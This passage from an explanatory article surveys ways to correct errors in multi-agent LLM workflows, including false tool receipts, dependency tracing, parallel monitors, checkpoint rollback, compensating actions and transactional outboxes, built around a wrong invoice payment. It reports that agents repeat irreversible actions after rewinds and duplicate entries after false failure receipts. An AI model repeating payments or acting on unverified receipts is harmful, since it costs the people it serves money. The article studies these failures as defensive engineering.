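Both edits showed the model the same correct value, so a model that merely copied what it saw should have done better with the false action than with the original history. Perhaps the models use the history to tell what work remains and don't return to a slot that looks finished. That would explain only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost, the share from the slot that the false action marked as done. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the 4.1 points lost on the other slots.

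In follow-ups on the same frozen runs, a note that only identified the wrong action had no detectable benefit over a neutral note. A note with only the right value gained 11.7 points over the original history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A loop that can detect errors but not repair them will therefore probably gain little from announcing them.

The other follow-up also repaired the grid, which made the clean history true. For GPT-5.5, the clean history still lowered recovery by 5.5 points, almost as much as the 6.0 points without the repair. For Claude Sonnet 5, a 5.1-point loss became a 2.2-point gain, though the gain is compatible with no effect. So at least for GPT-5.5, the mismatch between the history and the grid can't be the only reason clean histories lowered recovery on this benchmark.

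### When a receipt is false

The AppWorld experiment is better evidence that the mismatch itself matters, because it varied the history and the world separately. A receipt is the message a tool returns to report whether an action succeeded. Pakhomov and colleagues froze 65 tasks just after an agent had changed a database, for example by saving a draft email. They either kept the success receipt or swapped in an error message stating that no data had changed. They also set the database to its state before or after the change, so that each receipt was true in one case and false in the other. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete the whole task, over 1,040 runs:

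| Receipt | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% (false receipt) | 49% (true receipt) |
| Failure | 45% (true receipt) | 38% (false receipt) |

The success receipt cost 16.9 points when the change was missing and gained 10.4 points when it was present. The interaction, meaning how much the receipt's effect depends on the world, is

10.4 − (−16.9) = 27.3 points,

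with a 97.5% interval from 14.2 to 41.5. With a true receipt, the models did about as well after a failed change as after a successful one. An agent can evidently recover from a failed action fairly well if it knows about the failure.

Even after a success receipt, the models repeated the request in 53% of runs when the change was missing, but in only 10% when it was present.

A false failure receipt can make an agent repeat an action. In the 40 tasks where the original action added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added an exact copy of it in 51.25% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 3.75% after a true success receipt. GPT-5.5 did so in 18.8% and 11.2% of runs, respectively, a difference that could be chance. If a correction loop marks a completed payment as failed, the agent may send it again.

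Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models, bringing the total to eight from four companies. The interaction was clearly positive for six of the eight at the 97.5% level and for seven at the 95% level. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, the model MASC's agents use, with an interaction of 2.4 points. It repeated the request in over half of its runs under every combination of receipt and database, so it may have ignored the receipt.

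### How far these results apply

The truthful note and the false action differ in more than truth. The note is a user message at the end of the history that leaves the wrong value visible and indicates that work remains, whereas the false action looks like the agent's own finished work. Models are more likely to challenge claims in user messages than their own (see the previous section), and this alone could favour the note. A false note and a truthful edit of the original action would help separate these explanations, but the experiment included neither. The AppWorld receipts have a similar problem. Only the failure message includes a statement that no data changed, and that statement may have prompted some of the duplicates.

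AgentCE-Bench's 24-step limit also affected some versions more than others. About 60% of runs with the truthful note used every step, compared with 80% of runs with the false action, so the limit may have cut off more late recoveries in the false-action runs. But the gap was already 26.2 points after six steps, when over 92% of the runs in each group were still going, so the limit did not create it.

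The right value came from the benchmark's answer key, but a live loop has only the correction agent's version. Pakhomov and colleagues did not test a confident note containing a wrong value. They also chose the states, so the effect sizes don't show how often the problem occurs in use. On AppWorld, all 72 successful writes in the original runs had actually changed the database, so they had to create the mismatch themselves.

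None of this directly tests MASC. Shen and colleagues replace a text output before any later agent reads it, so no grid or bank account still holds the old value. The false-action experiment rewrites an action that has already run, so it would apply if a developer extended MASC's rule to tool calls. For example, a loop that flagged the payer's step and rewrote it as a payment of $1,000 would create this kind of false history.

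### Tracing the steps that used an error

An error can spread through the agents' work before it changes anything outside. Suppose the loop finds the wrong total when the history looks like this:

| Step | What the agent did | What it used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader recorded a total of $10,000 | The invoice |
| 2 | Reader recorded the supplier's bank details | The invoice |
| 3 | Approver approved $10,000 | Step 1 |
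| 4 | Approver confirmed that the supplier is on the company's list | Step 2 and the list |
| 5 | Payer drafted a transfer of $10,000 but did not send it | Steps 2 and 3 |

One option is to correct step 1 and rerun everything after it. *CausalFlow* (2026) takes this approach, treating each step as dependent on all the earlier ones. This is simple, but it also reruns steps 2 and 4, which were fine.

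*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu et al., 2026) uses recorded links instead. Each step stores the identifiers of the messages, memories and tool results it relied on. A program follows these links forward from the error and collects every step that depends on it, directly or through other steps. In this example, it finds steps 3 and 5. It leaves out steps 2 and 4 because they came after the error but don't depend on it.

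The program then checks whether the affected claims have independent support. A claim that rests on both a faulty memory and a sound database result may still be right, so the system keeps it. The system invalidates the steps that lost their support and reruns the ones the final answer needs, in their original order. For the invoice, the approver has to decide again before the payer can write a new draft.

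The rule for keeping steps is too lenient for payments. It keeps any step with one sound source, even if that source supports only part of the content. The payer's draft uses the correct bank details from step 2, so the rule could keep a $10,000 transfer. A payment system should check the support for each field separately, which would keep the bank details and reject the amount.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases in which they had planted errors in the agent's long-term memory. They loaded each repaired memory into a fresh system and reran the last request to see whether the failure returned.

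| Method | Cases repaired | Repaired cases that failed again | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace links, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Trace links, rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |
| Let a language model choose the repairs | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |

Selective rerunning saved a lot of computation, but many of its repairs did not last. For a payment, 18 extra model calls cost little compared with a $9,000 mistake, so rerunning more steps is probably the better choice. The system was also told in advance which memories were faulty, while a live loop has to identify them. If the harness failed to record a link, the program could miss a step that used the error.

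EDGE's dependency graph, which Hou and colleagues built from collections of failed runs, answers a different question. It links types of error instead of individual steps. The graph includes a link from type A to type B if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A. The strength of a link is

w = √(share of runs with both in which A comes first × [P(B | A) − P(B | no A)]).

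EDGE has a language model list the errors in a run, then uses links between error types to suggest related types for a second look. In one collection, for example, formatting errors led to failures in handling context. If error type A comes first in 80% of the runs that contain both A and B, and B occurs in 60% of runs with A but 20% of runs without it, the link from A to B has weight w = √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.57.

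The graph helps a model identify what went wrong, but helps much less with locating it. On one set of runs, it raised GPT-oss-120B's score for identifying error types from 25.8 to 37.2 out of 100. The share of errors with both type and location correct rose from 4.6% to only 9.5%. Hou and colleagues kept tool outputs fixed when they tested the graph's links, so the tests don't cover errors that spread through a tool, such as a wrong total that changes a bank balance. A loop could use EDGE to choose which kinds of later error to look for, but it would still need recorded links between steps to find the ones that used the wrong total.

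### Checking while the agents carry on

How many of an error's effects there are to trace depends partly on whether the agents wait for the detector. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a separate model examines selected outputs while the workflow continues. If it finds an error with enough confidence, the system restores a snapshot from before the faulty step and reruns that step, adding to the prompt a diagnosis, repair instructions, and the failed output as an example of what to avoid. The workflow then continues from the new result.

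When a Llama model monitored an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 69.9% to 74.4%. Tasks on the maths benchmark took an average of 15.0 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds without monitoring. With a second copy of Qwen as the monitor, the average score across the four benchmarks was nearly the same, but the maths tasks took an average of 22.7 seconds.

Adding the diagnosis did not always help. On maths and code, it lowered the average from 69.0% to 68.3% when the agent answered without step-by-step reasoning, and raised it from 71.5% to 72.2% when the agent reasoned first. The differences are small, but Liang and colleagues suggest that the failed output in the prompt may confuse an agent that doesn't reason about it. This fits the earlier evidence on models copying from wrong drafts.

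For a payment system, the more serious problem is that the original workflow keeps running after the monitor finds an error. Liang and colleagues list this as a waste of resources, and on their benchmarks it is only that, because every task ends in text or code. In the invoice system, the payer could send the money while the monitor was still examining the total. Checking in parallel works for drafts and calculations, but the harness should wait for the check to finish before it runs an action with outside effects.

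### Rewinding the history and the environment together

If an action has already changed files, the harness can return both the history and the files to an earlier point. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both in a checkpoint at each model call. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a summary of the failed attempt. The harness restores that checkpoint, then adds the summary to the history.

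They tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering assignments, removing one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Restore the history but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restore the files but not the history | 65.9% |
| Restore both but add no summary | 51.2% |

Restoring only the history was worse than never rewinding. The agent then works in the damaged files while reading a history from before the damage, much like the models with the false action on AgentCE-Bench. Leaving out the summary also did harm, probably because the agent repeated its mistake.

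One assignment shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images, then catalogue a set of files without changing six that were deliberately broken. It ran the catalogue tool with the wrong setting and overwrote those six files. An agent without rewinding made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it ran the catalogue tool, kept the repairs and completed the assignment.

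These results are far better than those for rollback in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues. The agent that produced them decided when to go back. After each submission it also received an accurate message about the first unmet requirement, and a live loop seldom has feedback that reliable.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't undo a network request or a bank transfer, and rewinding the history after such an action removes the record of it, so the agent may repeat it. In *ACRFence* (2026), a coding agent that returned to a checkpoint from before an irreversible action repeated the action in all ten trials, but never repeated it without the restore. If a repeated payment carries a new reference number, the bank may not recognise it as a duplicate. The harness should therefore keep the original reference number and the bank's confirmation somewhere that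 rewinding doesn't affect.

### Offsetting an action with another action

When the harness can't restore an outside system, an agent may be able to compensate by taking a second action that offsets the first, such as cancelling a booking. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described compensation for databases in 1987 as part of the saga pattern, which splits a long job into smaller ones, each with its own compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) describes two recent versions for agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse.

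*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the model's judgement. The system logs every tool call and stores pairs of actions in which the second undoes the first, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". If a call fails, the system retries it or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it undoes the completed actions, starting with those that depend on others, and adds a report to the agent's history. Suppose one agent has changed a customer's flight, but the change to the hotel fails. The system reverses the flight change, and the next agent can see from the report that it should not charge a change fee.

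The system's weak point is that it assumes a tool has no side effects when it finds no compensating action for it. It would therefore skip compensation for a bank transfer that has no matching "cancel" tool. A safer default is to treat such a tool as irreversible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether the system can compensate them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group.

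### Holding an action until the checks are done

Finding the error before the action leaves the system is better still. A transaction groups actions so that they take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction so that the group takes effect only if the task's conditions hold. Otherwise, the system undoes what the agent has done so far or compensates for it.

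*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles reversible and irreversible actions differently. It runs reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, immediately and compensates for them if the transaction fails. It holds emails and transfers until the whole transaction is ready. With failures injected into 30% of tool calls, the agent completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks without leaving stray or duplicate effects. A simpler system that replayed from checkpoints completed 16, so Atomix had no real advantage there. It did have an advantage with irreversible messages, sending all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones.

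*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds actions that affect outside systems in an outbox, and records which earlier results influenced each one. These records can expose problems that no single step reveals, such as when an agent reads a log that contains a password, summarises it and puts the summary in a team message. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in the paper's test, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14.

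Neither system can detect by itself that $10,000 is the wrong amount. Atomix leaves such checks to the developer, and both systems depend on the developer to route every outside action through them. While the transfer is waiting, the loop can compare it with the invoice. The history should show the transfer as queued during that time, because an agent that reads a success receipt may tell the supplier that the money is on its way.

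### A procedure for four cases

Few systems offer even part of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. The procedure below combines the findings above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

The harness should first query the outside system, since a receipt can be false or missing. If a payment call times out, the money may have left before the connection failed. Looking up the payment's reference number at the bank shows whether it did. The harness also needs the recorded links to find every effect of the wrong total, because one error can produce several of these cases at once.

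| Case | Undo | Verify | Show in the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has read the output | Only the output | The new total against the invoice | The corrected total |
| Other agents have read it | Every approval, draft and summary that used it | Each field in the steps the loop keeps | The corrected total, the withdrawn approval and the new decision |
| The world has changed reversibly | The outside effects, latest first, then the steps behind them | The outside system's state, with a new query | The original action, its reversal and what remains to be done |
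| The world has changed irreversibly | Whatever is still reversible | The exact effect, and whether anything else depends on it | The original action, the remaining harm and what the agents must not repeat |

**If nobody has read the output**, the loop can replace $10,000 with $1,000 once the new total passes a check against the invoice, and keep the original in the separate log. This is the case MASC handles.

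If other agents have already read the wrong total, the harness should first block the payer, then correct the total, have the approver decide again, and discard the old draft transfer. A short message can prevent confusion: "The approval of $10,000 is withdrawn because it relied on a wrong total. Wait for a new approval before paying."

**The effects can be reversed.** Suppose the payer has scheduled the transfer for tomorrow and a budget agent has recorded the expense. The harness should cancel the transfer, reverse the budget entry and then redo the approval. It should not schedule the $1,000 transfer until the bank shows the first one as cancelled, or both may go through. The history should keep the original transfer and its cancellation, so that an agent that later finds both on the bank statement can understand them. If the harness can rewind everything the agent changed, it can also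 shorten the history, but should add a summary of the failed attempt. If the cancellation comes too late, the payment becomes irreversible.

**The world has changed irreversibly.** Once the transfer has settled, the company can only ask for the money back or agree on a credit against future invoices. The harness should stop any action that relies on the payment being correct and hand the case to a person, who can contact the supplier. A history that showed only a corrected $1,000 invoice would be dangerous here, because the payer might treat the invoice as unpaid and send another $1,000. A more useful entry would be:

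"The company paid $10,000 on this invoice, and the bank confirms that the transfer has settled. The correct total was $1,000, so the supplier owes $9,000. We have asked for a refund but have not received it. Do not pay this invoice again."

When the refund arrives, the harness should confirm it with the bank and add a new message. Until then, any agent that prepares the accounts should count the $9,000 as money the supplier owes.
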